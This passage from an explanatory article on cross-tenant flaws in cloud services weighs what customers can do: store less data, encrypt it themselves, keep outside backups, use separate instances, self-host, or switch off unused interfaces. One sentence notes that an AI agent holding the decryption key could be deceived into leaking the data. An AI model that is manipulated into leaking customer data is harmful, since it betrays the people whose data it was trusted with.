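Storing less data in a service limits what an attacker can take, whatever the fault. The data that Mollema could read in Entra included BitLocker keys, which unlock the encrypted disks of a company's computers. Companies keep copies there to recover locked machines. A company that stored them elsewhere would not have exposed them through this flaw, but it would have had to run and protect another store. Companies also cannot remove data that the service needs. Entra, for example, cannot sign in users it does not list. Even removing data that the service can work without has a downside, since a company that deletes old projects from Asana loses a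 history that its staff or agents may want to consult.

Encryption protects against a faulty tenant check only if the customer encrypts the data before sending it and keeps the key outside the service. Tenant B's client would then receive text it could not read. But the service could not search or summarize the text either, and an agent working with the text would need the key, so a deceived agent could still leak the contents. Many cloud services offer a more convenient option, where the customer controls a key that the provider's software uses to decrypt data on request. That software may also decrypt data for a request it should have refused. The customer can withdraw the key after discovering a leak, but by then an attacker may have copied everything.

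Neither form of encryption stops an attacker from deleting or overwriting data, as the Cosmos DB flaw would have allowed. To guard against that loss, a customer needs a backup that the faulty service cannot reach. One of the developers InfoQ quotes had argued for years, without success, for keeping copies of critical data at a second provider or on the company's own machines. Such copies cost money, and they also need protection because thieves could steal the data from them.

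A separate instance is a copy of the service with its own machinery and keys. Microsoft runs separate national clouds for some customers, and these sign their tokens with their own keys, so Mollema thinks an attacker in the public cloud probably could not have used the Entra flaw against a national one. But customers within a national cloud still share it, and Mollema suspects the attack would have worked between them, but was unable to test this. A "private" account on a shared service may offer even less separation, as Cosmos DB's network limits showed.

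Customers can also run the software themselves, which removes the other tenants, but they must then find and install patches on their own. Another developer in the InfoQ discussion argued that most organizations do this worse than a large cloud provider, although a failure at such a provider can harm far more customers at once. A third replied that a company's own systems usually do not expose management interfaces to the internet. The safer choice depends largely on whether the company has people who can maintain the system, and a small company often does not.

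Turning off interfaces that nobody needs has little downside and sometimes protects customers from a flaw. An earlier Cosmos DB flaw affected only some of the customers who had enabled Jupyter Notebook, a tool for exploring data, according to Microsoft's *Update on vulnerability in the Azure Cosmos DB Jupyter Notebook feature* (2021). In 2026, however, a flaw in one Cosmos DB query language exposed databases that had never used that language.

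The provider also has to keep a disabled interface off. On March 30, 2026, Railway accidentally turned on caching for about 0.05 percent of its customers' domains, though their owners had left it disabled. Caching stores a reply and reuses it for later visitors, so for 52 minutes these websites may have sent pages meant for one logged-in user to someone else.
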